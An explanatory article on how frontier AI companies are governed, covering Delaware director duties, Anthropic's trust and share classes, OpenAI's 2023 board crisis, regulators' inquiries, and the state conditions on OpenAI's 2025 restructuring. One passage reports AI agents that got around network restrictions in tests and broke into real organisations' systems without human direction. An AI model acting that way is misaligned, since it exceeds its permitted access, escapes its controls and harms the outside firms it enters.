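# Government oversight of how frontier AI companies are run

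## Who runs a frontier AI company, and what powers governments have over it

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has owners, a board of directors and a chief executive, who decide who leads the company, what legal form it takes and which risks it runs. This internal control is commercial governance. Public regulation means binding rules that a public body makes or enforces on a company from outside. Governments have usually left decisions such as the choice of chief executive to the company. Since 2023, however, state prosecutors, ministers, legislatures and the White House have all taken action over how frontier AI companies are run, and people disagree sharply about where commercial governance should end and public regulation begin.

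The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing some company law. Most of the relevant law comes from Delaware, the US state where OpenAI's operating company, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet are incorporated.

### What directors owe, and to whom

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them. A dismissed chief executive may have a contractual right to severance pay but has no right to keep the job. The board hires executives to run the firm day to day, supervises them and approves the largest decisions. Outside a few industries, such as banking, no public official has to approve the board's choice of chief executive.

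Directors owe the organisation a fiduciary duty to inform themselves before they decide (the duty of care) and to act in good faith for the organisation, not for their own gain (the duty of loyalty). Shareholders can sue over a breach, usually on the company's behalf, so that any damages go to the company. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duty to its stated purpose, and the state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue them if they neglect it.

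Courts seldom punish directors for a decision that turned out badly. Under the business judgment rule, a Delaware judge presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. A plaintiff must overturn that presumption before the judge will consider whether the decision was good. Courts defer to directors in this way because judges look at a decision years later, knowing how it ended, and because shareholders generally want directors to take risks that a personally liable director would refuse. A plaintiff can overturn the presumption by showing that the directors stood to gain personally, acted in bad faith or barely looked at what they were approving. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court found the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, grossly negligent because they had approved its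 sale at a two-hour meeting without reading the merger agreement. Delaware's legislature responded the next year by letting companies shield their directors from damages for carelessness.

Under the Caremark standard, directors can be liable even if they never made a decision about a problem because nobody told them of it. The standard is named after a 1996 decision about a healthcare company whose staff had paid doctors for referrals. As the Delaware Supreme Court restated it in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), directors are liable for failed oversight if they utterly failed to set up a system for bringing problems to the board, or set one up and then consciously ignored it. Plaintiffs usually lose, but the court let a claim go forward in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after listeria in Blue Bell ice cream had killed three people. Blue Bell's board had no food-safety committee and no routine for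 hearing safety reports. The court reasoned that food safety is among the most important concerns for a company that makes only ice cream.

The directors of a frontier AI company would struggle to argue that model safety matters less to their business than listeria does to an ice-cream maker's. But a Caremark claim belongs to the company, so harm to outsiders counts only as far as it also harms the company. Judges have also tied the standard mostly to breaches of law. In 2009 the Delaware Court of Chancery refused to hold Citigroup's directors liable for missing the danger in subprime mortgages, which it regarded as a business risk. A board that knowingly takes a large but lawful risk with a model is therefore unlikely to be held liable under Caremark, and more risks are lawful where legislatures have passed few AI statutes.

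### Founders, a nonprofit and a trust

Frontier AI companies differ in who picks their directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each and give him a majority of all votes, so he can replace the directors who could dismiss him. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a similar class of shares. Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's models, has no public shareholders of its own, and its head answers to Alphabet's management. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of SpaceX, which Musk also controls.

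OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose that directors must weigh with shareholders' interests. Directors mostly decide for themselves how to balance the two. Delaware's statute protects their decision if they were informed and disinterested and a person of sound judgment could have approved it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The people the public purpose is meant to benefit cannot sue under that provision. A company can also give up PBC status. xAI began as a PBC in Nevada but had dropped the form by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025.

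A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's PBC under conditions that two state attorneys general obtained in 2025. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust instead of a nonprofit parent. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and their main power is to choose directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public, describes the arrangement. The company listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026.

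Anthropic has five classes of stock, and the public can buy one of them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, likens the design to Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies and also to the New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the board. Three of the classes matter for control:

- Class A, the public's shares, carries one vote each.
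- Class F is a single share that belongs to a company formed by seven of Anthropic's founders. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, however many Class A shares Anthropic issues.
- Class T belongs to the trust. It carries no general vote, but the trust uses it to elect and remove a majority of the directors, four out of seven, as The Tech Portal reported in *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

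The trust's appointments include Jay Kreps, a software executive, in 2024, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025 and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. The founders' share decides who fills the other three seats, so the trust and the founders together choose the whole board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The founders act by majority, so any four of the seven can direct the 50.1%. Without a majority, their votes generally follow those of the Class A holders.

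If the trustees came to believe that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was taking reckless risks, they could not dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. They also have no authority over strategy or daily management. They would have to persuade the four directors they elect, who form a majority of the board and could vote him out. If those four refused, the trustees could remove them and elect others. The founders' 50.1% would not block this, because it does not count in the election of the trust's directors. On paper, then, the trust can change the company's leadership against the founders' wishes, but only slowly and indirectly.

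Whether the trust could survive the attempt depends on who can change it, and the accounts of that are less reassuring. The lawyers who designed the trust called it a modest experiment in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They gave a supermajority of stockholders a check on the trustees, and set the required supermajority to rise over time as the technology grew more powerful. Fortune (2026) reported in June on a law paper that judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The share classes have changed since then. After a close reading of the new filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders receive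 Class E stock, which carries votes only on certain limited matters, and this would fit his reading. If he is right, the trust is a strong check on the founders only while a good part of the staff wants it to be. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety.

The founders' share can also lapse. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus, a 450-day period begins if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. When that period ends, the company takes the share back without paying for it. The trust would keep its seats, and ordinary shareholders would elect the other directors. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Staggered terms slow a hostile takeover because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at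 one election.

Nasdaq's rules impose fewer requirements on Anthropic than on most listed firms. Because one holder controls the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" and does not need an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that it has used this exemption to seat Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. That is a sensible precaution under Caremark, since Blue Bell's directors had no such committee. Anthropic itself chose to have the safety committee, the trust and the founders' share, and no public official appoints the trustees.

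### Three decisions, three legal answers

Within a few months, a frontier AI company could replace its chief executive, shelve a finished model and run a test in which its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) break into another firm's computers. All three events would result from decisions inside the company, but the law would treat each one differently.

The board decides whether to change the company's leader, and the business judgment rule protects that decision. A minister usually has no power to reverse it. Shelving the model is also a business judgment, and no general law obliges a company to release a product. But a listed company may have to tell investors if shelving the model changes its prospects, and some AI statutes require reports about the danger that led to the decision.

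*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes real break-ins by AI agents, drawing on the findings of a scientific panel that the United Nations set up. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

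The business judgment rule protects directors from their own shareholders, so it would not protect the company from a claim by a firm whose computers its agents had entered. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and it lets victims sue. It is hard to say whether a company "intends" a break-in that its agents devised unprompted, but a negligence claim would not require proof of intent. For the directors, the relevant standard would be Caremark. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its significance only after an audit in July, so a court would ask whether anyone was supposed to tell the board in between.

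Rosenbacke and colleagues draw a harsher lesson from the episode. They write that outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but they found no laboratory that had described who outside the company can stop anything.

### The powers that governments already have

Governments have powers over these companies, though legislators created most of those powers for other purposes. Governments can use each one only when a particular kind of event occurs.

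| Power | Who typically holds it | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Charity supervision | State attorneys general; the Charity Commission in England and Wales | A nonprofit's assets may be leaving their stated purpose |
| Consumer protection | US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general | A company deceives consumers or treats them unfairly |
| Competition law | FTC, US Justice Department, European Commission, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority | A merger, an agreement between rivals or abuse of a dominant position |
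| Securities law | SEC | A company sells securities or misleads investors |
| Investment screening | A US interagency committee (CFIUS); Britain's Cabinet Office | An investor, usually foreign, buys control or a sensitive stake |
| Export control | US Commerce Department | Controlled technology goes to a foreign country or person |
| Procurement | Any department that buys, above all defence | A company seeks or holds a government contract |
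| AI statutes | The EU's AI Office, some US states | A company develops or supplies a model that meets a legal threshold, often one of computing power |
| Voluntary agreements | Governments that negotiate them | The company signs |

Hardly any of these triggers is a judgment that a company has a bad board. Securities law, for example, required Anthropic to disclose its share classes before it could sell stock, and without that requirement the public would know far less about them. The SEC can require an accurate account of a structure in which seven people outvote everyone else, but it does not rule on whether the structure is wise. The cover of Anthropic's filing carries the standard warning that the SEC has neither approved nor disapproved the securities, and that claiming otherwise is a crime.

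Officials can use a power outside its usual setting, as the US government did when it used export control in its disputes with Anthropic. They can also pressure a company through threats or persuasion without issuing a formal order, a practice American lawyers call jawboning. Jawboning is not in the table because it has no legal trigger, which is a large part of why officials like it and why critics object to it.

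AI statutes come closest to governing companies as companies, but unevenly, because many of the duties they impose are tied to a model. In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that testing a model before release catches less than it used to, because users can later make the same model more capable with extra computing power or better tools. They want lawmakers to add other layers, including "entity governance", more commonly called entity-based regulation, which means rules that apply to the company and its internal controls, whichever model it is building. Several of the paper's contributors work at Google DeepMind, so this is partly a regulated industry's view of its own regulation.

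Science and technology ministries most often lead on AI policy, but they hold few of the powers in the table. In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is the ministry that knows the most about the models, but it has to work largely by agreement. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, depends on developers' cooperation to test frontier models. The competition authority can block mergers, and the Cabinet Office can block investments on security grounds.

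## The dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

In November 2023 the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had six directors. Three ran the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside and held no OpenAI shares. They were Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora. Investors could not elect or remove directors, and Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

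The nonprofit's purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, so this was also the directors' duty. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most of what people can. Any four directors could dismiss the chief executive, and on Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed him.

### Five days in November

OpenAI (2023) announced that day that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that the directors no longer had confidence in him. They gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They took Brockman off the board but said he would keep his job at the company. Brockman quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed reports of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

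*Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, gives the most careful dated account of what followed, drawing on both companies' internal documents. The board had not consulted Microsoft and gave it less than an hour's notice of the announcement. OpenAI's executives then pressed the directors to take Altman back. Sutskever later recalled in a pre-trial deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, that the executives told the directors at one meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with the mission.

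Legally, she had a point, because the company's survival was only a means to the nonprofit's purpose. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but not in these. Most of the staff had a more personal reason to disagree. They held stakes in the company, and investors had been preparing to buy some of those stakes at a price valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he had hired Altman to lead a new AI laboratory inside Microsoft. On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's staff, including Sutskever, signed a public letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft confirmed on Tuesday morning that it would hire any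 of them who wanted to join, and late that evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive.

Toner and McCauley resigned from the board, Sutskever lost his seat, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined the board. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings and gave it up in July 2024.

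Nobody had legally overruled the board, and it held the same powers on Tuesday night as on Friday morning. But if it had used them to keep the chief executive out, most of the employees would have left.

### What the law firm found and what witnesses swore

On 8 December a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. Their report stayed private, but OpenAI released a summary in March 2024.

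According to the summary, the old board had described its decision and its reasons accurately. Trust between the directors and Altman had broken down. The directors had expected his removal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They had also acted hastily, without warning any of the main parties, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. Taylor told reporters that the review had found that the old board acted in good faith, according to OODAloop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

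WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Good Morning America reported this as a finding that the removal was not warranted, which is a stronger claim. Under the business judgment rule, a board may dismiss a chief executive even when it is not obliged to. If anyone had challenged the decision in court, the board's haste would have been the weak point.

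The summary also says WilmerHale found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or partners. Both sides have argued over this finding since. If it is right, the dispute in November 2023 was about candour, and is a poor example of a board trying to stop a dangerous project.

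Evidence from 2026 makes the sentence harder to accept as it stands. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026, and people on both sides of the dismissal testified under oath. Toner told the jury by video that the dismissal had no single cause. She described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Newsday, 2026).

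Much of the written case against Altman came from Sutskever, who testified that he had gathered evidence for about a year, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. He said in his deposition that one of the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for screenshots. Sutskever wanted Altman fired, and he sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it in a self-deleting email because he feared a leak, and he did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

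One part of the memo dealt with the deployment safety board, an internal panel that reviewed models before release. Murati testified about what appears to be the same episode. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that she said Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the panel. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board of directors had also been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 without telling them, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

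WilmerHale may still have been right that lost trust drove the decision. But the directors had been told they could not trust Altman's word on matters that included a safety review, and a board that meets a few times a year depends on the chief executive's word for most of what it knows. Problems of candour and problems of safety are therefore less distinct than the summary implies.

Sutskever conceded several of the weaknesses in the evidence. Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. He had not asked the relevant lawyer about the safety panel, and he did not know whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review after all. His claim that Altman had lost an earlier job at the start-up investor Y Combinator for similar behaviour rested on Murati's account of a conversation with a colleague, which he never checked with that colleague. He called the board's process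 rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

Murati had wanted Altman to stay. Khaleej Times reports that she pressed the directors to justify his dismissal more fully because she feared the company would fall apart. The witnesses also had their own interests, as Murati and Sutskever now run rival AI companies, and Zilis works for Musk and has four children with him.

Musk's lawyer told Altman that four witnesses, Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati, had sworn that he lied to or misled them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Altman disagreed. He blamed misunderstandings and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Musk's claims concerned the charity's purpose, so the jury did not have to decide whether the dismissal was justified.

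### What ministers said

Two weeks before the dismissal, Britain hosted a summit of governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park, where leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Two British ministers responsible for AI gave evidence to Parliament soon after Altman's return. Neither they nor the members who questioned them mentioned OpenAI or the dismissal.

Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, appeared first, before the Communications and Digital Select Committee on 28 November. In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), the Bishop of Leeds suggested that the government might gain some control over the technology but none over the commercial drive behind it. Camrose replied that he would not call commerce the main drive, and that the companies were working openly with the government. Asked what would happen if a company ignored the government's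 safety suggestions, he said that it might be breaking an existing rule and that, if it was not, its refusal would be evidence that the government needed to regulate.

Michelle Donelan, the science secretary and Camrose's superior, gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 13 December. The committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) records that Graham Stringer, a Labour member, asked her about Harvard academics who feared that a small number of clever libertarians with little regard for democracy controlled the technology companies. Donelan rejected the description, pointing out that the companies had volunteered for testing and had published their safety policies when she asked. She said they were themselves uneasy about "marking their own homework". Greg Clark, the committee's chair, answered that large companies would say that, since market leaders often welcome rules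 that block those behind them. Donelan planned no AI bill for that session of Parliament.

Jean-Noël Barrot, France's digital minister, publicly told Altman and his team that they would be welcome in France. Brando Benifei, one of the two members of the European Parliament leading its work on the EU's AI Act, said the turmoil showed that Europe could not rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders. At the time, France, Germany and Italy were pressing for self-regulation of the most capable models, but in December the Act's negotiators agreed on binding duties instead.

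### Had Microsoft taken control?

One British authority, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), did open an inquiry because of the dismissal. On 8 December 2023, it invited comments on whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI now amounted to a merger, citing the November events. If Microsoft could bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed, it might control the company.

British merger law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy, for instance by vetoing proposals. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy without a majority of votes. The highest is a controlling interest, which is outright legal control. Moving to a higher level can count as a new merger, and the CMA can then examine whether it harms competition if the target's British sales or the combined market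 share is large enough.

The CMA concluded, and Microsoft conceded, that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019. But the CMA normally has four months to act once a merger is complete and the facts are known, and that deadline had long passed. Its staff had not thought the 2019 deal worth investigating because OpenAI then sold nothing in Britain. They looked again in early 2023, when Microsoft told them about its $10 billion investment, and decided that Microsoft's level of influence had not changed. The CMA could therefore act only if it showed that Microsoft had moved from material influence to de facto control.

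Its officials examined three sources of power:

- **Investment and governance.** Microsoft was the largest investor but could not appoint a director. Earlier agreements had let it appoint one to the nonprofit's board, and it never had.
- **Computing power.** Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier, which the CMA regarded as a means of exerting significant pressure.
- **Intellectual property.** Microsoft held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology. In 2023 OpenAI raised with Microsoft a plan to work with one of Microsoft's competitors, and the collaboration did not go ahead. A deal with Apple did.

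During the inquiry, OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence over it, but by September 2024 it was telling the CMA about Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs. The published decision leaves out the details as commercially confidential.

The CMA found that Microsoft had played no part in Altman's dismissal and had little direct contact with the directors afterwards, and judged it "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". It thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but staff and executives had organised the letter, and Microsoft was consulted on the new board only through Altman and had no decisive say. ABC7 News reported that Nadella, testifying in 2026, denied demanding Altman's return and said Microsoft had sought clarity from the board while preparing to hire OpenAI's staff if necessary. The two accounts are compatible,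 but Microsoft's offer to hire all the staff created considerable pressure even if Microsoft never demanded Altman's return.

In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. The CMA therefore had no merger to review and did not assess whether the partnership harmed competition. It added that its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

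The timing of the CMA's decision helped Microsoft. The CMA assessed whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI as of the decision, more than a year after the dismissal. By then OpenAI had raised money from other investors, and in January 2025 Microsoft had relaxed its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing. The CMA said it relied particularly on these changes. An inquiry that finished in early 2024 would have examined an OpenAI more dependent on Microsoft, though it might well have reached the same result.

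Critics suspected that politics had influenced the decision. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove, who saw the clearance as a sign that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. The formal inquiry lasted one day, but this is weak evidence of political influence because the CMA had done its work in the fifteen months before the formal launch. However, ministers were openly pressing regulators to support economic growth, and in January 2025 they had replaced the CMA's chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business. The decision sets out enough evidence of OpenAI's independence to justify the outcome, though political influence remains possible.

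The European Commission began a parallel check in January 2024 and took less time. EU merger law applies only if one company gains lasting control of another, meaning decisive influence over it, whereas British law also covers the lower threshold of material influence. In June 2024 the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, announced that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. She turned to competition law on agreements between companies and said the Commission would ask for more information about the exclusivity terms.

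In the United States, the FTC instead used its power to study industries, which does not require it to suspect a breach of law. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Alphabet and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. FTC staff reported a year later that the cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue, rights of consultation and control, and commitments that the AI developers would spend much of the invested money on the investor's computing services. The staff warned that such terms could make it expensive for a developer to change supplier, leave rivals short of computing power and skilled staff, and give the investor sensitive information about its partner's technology.

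The FTC's study power covers how a company is managed, so its staff could have asked more about how OpenAI's leadership had changed. But the study could only lead to a report, not an order against anyone, and the directors who had dismissed Altman sat on the board of a nonprofit. Nonprofits mostly fall outside the FTC's authority.

### What investors had been told

The board's phrase about candour also drew the attention of the SEC. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2024 that the SEC was examining whether OpenAI had misled its investors, and that it had subpoenaed documents from the company in December 2023. OpenAI was not a listed company, but the American ban on securities fraud also covers private sales of shares.

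An SEC investigator could therefore read Altman's internal messages and compare what he knew with what investors heard, but could not investigate his candor with the directors for its own sake. Misleading the board about a safety review would be securities fraud only if investors had received a false or misleading account of something that mattered to their decision to invest. WilmerHale's finding that the board had not dismissed him over statements to investors did not settle whether those statements were true, because it concerned the directors' motives. The SEC does not normally confirm its investigations or announce when it closes them, so the public may learn nothing from an inquiry of this kind.

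### Whether anyone outside should have judged the board

None of these agencies asked whether the directors had been right to dismiss Altman, and there is a good case that none should have. The dispute was about whether a handful of people could trust one another. Some of the evidence was secondhand, and WilmerHale needed three months to assess it. A minister with the power to confirm or reverse the dismissal would have had to decide within days, under pressure from Microsoft and from hundreds of employees about to resign, or leave the company without settled leadership. Officials also knew little about the models. Sam Cannicott, an official who appeared with Camrose, told the committee that only industry was evaluating frontier models at that time. The power to reinstate a chief executive would presumably also let a government remove one it disliked.

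One counterargument is that in November 2023 the board was the only binding check on OpenAI's safety decisions. The EU had not yet agreed on its AI Act. President Biden had signed an executive order on 30 October that would require developers to report their safety tests, but the requirement had not taken effect. Britain's testing body, AISI, was about a month old and relied on companies' consent. Toner and McCauley made this argument in The Economist in May 2024, writing that they had come to believe self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit and calling on governments to regulate. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept this account of events, and that WilmerHale had rejected the idea that a safety concern required Altman's removal.

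Altman's supporters see the staff letter as the people who knew him best correcting a hasty decision by directors who saw the company a few times a year. His critics say that employees with valuable stakes and an offer of jobs from the largest investor overturned the judgment of the only people whose duty was to the public purpose. Both accounts fit the facts. But even if the directors were wrong about Altman, leaving the decision to the company meant in practice leaving it to whoever could get the staff to threaten to leave. The letter and Microsoft's offer would have worked just as well against a board with a sound safety reason, unless the board could have persuaded the staff of it.

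This does not mean that an official should have ruled on the dismissal. Toner and McCauley's remedy was public rules on safety, which would make less depend on who runs the company. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI had grown less focused on research and more on commercial products during her time there, The Mendocino Voice reports. Her testimony gives some reason to think that the need for such rules had become more urgent.

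The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated, and California, where it had its headquarters, supervised charities and could ask whether the nonprofit's directors were serving its purpose. They pressed that question about a year after the dismissal, when OpenAI proposed to change its structure.

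## The conditions two states set for OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's parent is a charity, and American states supervise charities. Two elected attorneys general, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California, therefore had a say in the restructuring. OpenAI, Inc. has been a Delaware nonprofit corporation since 2015, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. For OpenAI, those people are "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice noted in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's charity statute also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

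Neither official had special authority over AI, but they could ask whether the nonprofit's assets still served its purpose. Its most valuable asset was its control of the business. States rarely intervene to this extent. When Delaware does, the case usually concerns a nonprofit hospital, a spokesman for Jennings said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*.

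### The plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI wanted to raise far more money than its founders had expected to need, and its old structure limited how much profit investors could take. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that the company planned to restructure. Under the plan OpenAI published in December, a new PBC would run the whole business. The nonprofit would receive shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science, but would no longer control the company. The attorneys general would also have lost most of their authority over OpenAI, because they supervise charities and the PBC would not have been controlled by one.

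Some of the opposition came from competitors. The Markup (2025) reported that Meta wrote to Bonta on 12 December, warning that start-ups would learn to use nonprofit tax status until they began to make money. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, was already suing OpenAI. The campaign group Public Citizen argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that the whole OpenAI group had functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. The same month, Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers, campaigners and former OpenAI staff, sent both attorneys general an open letter.

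On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), the company told Bonta that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. The Delaware Department of Justice credits the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, and the campaigners also claim credit. The attorneys general have the better evidence, since OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, acknowledged changing the plan in discussions with the two states.

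Negotiations over the details took almost six more months. Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to help her office. OpenAI signed a memorandum with California on 27 October 2025, Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, and the restructuring went ahead.

Not For Private Gain compared the result with what came before in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The table gives the main points.

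| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appointments to the PBC's board, and safety and security decisions |
| Does the nonprofit govern AGI once it exists? | Yes | No | No |
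| What is its financial stake? | About 2% of the shares, plus all profits above a cap | Shares worth about $30 billion, 9–19% of the company | 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

The group called the outcome a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It could not tell whether the nonprofit had done well financially, because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the old profit caps or the full terms of the warrant. The warrant entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain notes that this gives the directors responsible for caution a reason to prefer speed.

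### What OpenAI promised California

Under paragraph 2 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors through a special class of shares, Class N. The Foundation can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not make that power exclusive. According to Not For Private Gain, the PBC's certificate of incorporation also lets two-thirds of the shareholders dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months. Investors could use this to remove directors who seemed too attached to the mission, although the Foundation would choose the replacements.

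Directors of an ordinary PBC can balance its purpose against profit. Under paragraph 8, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests or any others. They can still weigh profit on other issues. Not For Private Gain called it unfortunate that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where the company's commercial interests could also conflict with the mission.

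Many decisions are both commercial and safety-related. Releasing a model a month early to beat a competitor, for instance, is a commercial decision with safety consequences. The paragraph settles part of the problem by counting everything the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does as a safety matter, so the directors cannot treat a release as purely commercial once the committee has taken it up.

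Paragraphs 9 to 11 cover the SSC, which belongs to the Foundation rather than the PBC and oversees how the whole group develops and deploys models. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give the SSC an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The SSC can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing this authority.

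The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the PBC's board. The memorandum named Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair when the restructuring took effect. He may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees. He receives everything the PBC's directors receive, plus any further information they get on safety.

These powers are strong on paper but have two weaknesses. The SSC's full authority comes from a September 2024 resolution that OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain analysed the deal. The requirement to warn the state covers changes to the committee's authority but not to its membership, so the Foundation's board could replace Kolter with a more accommodating chair without telling Bonta, provided the new chair did not sit on the PBC's board.

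Under paragraph 18, members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the PBC must be available every quarter. OpenAI must also give the office timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission.

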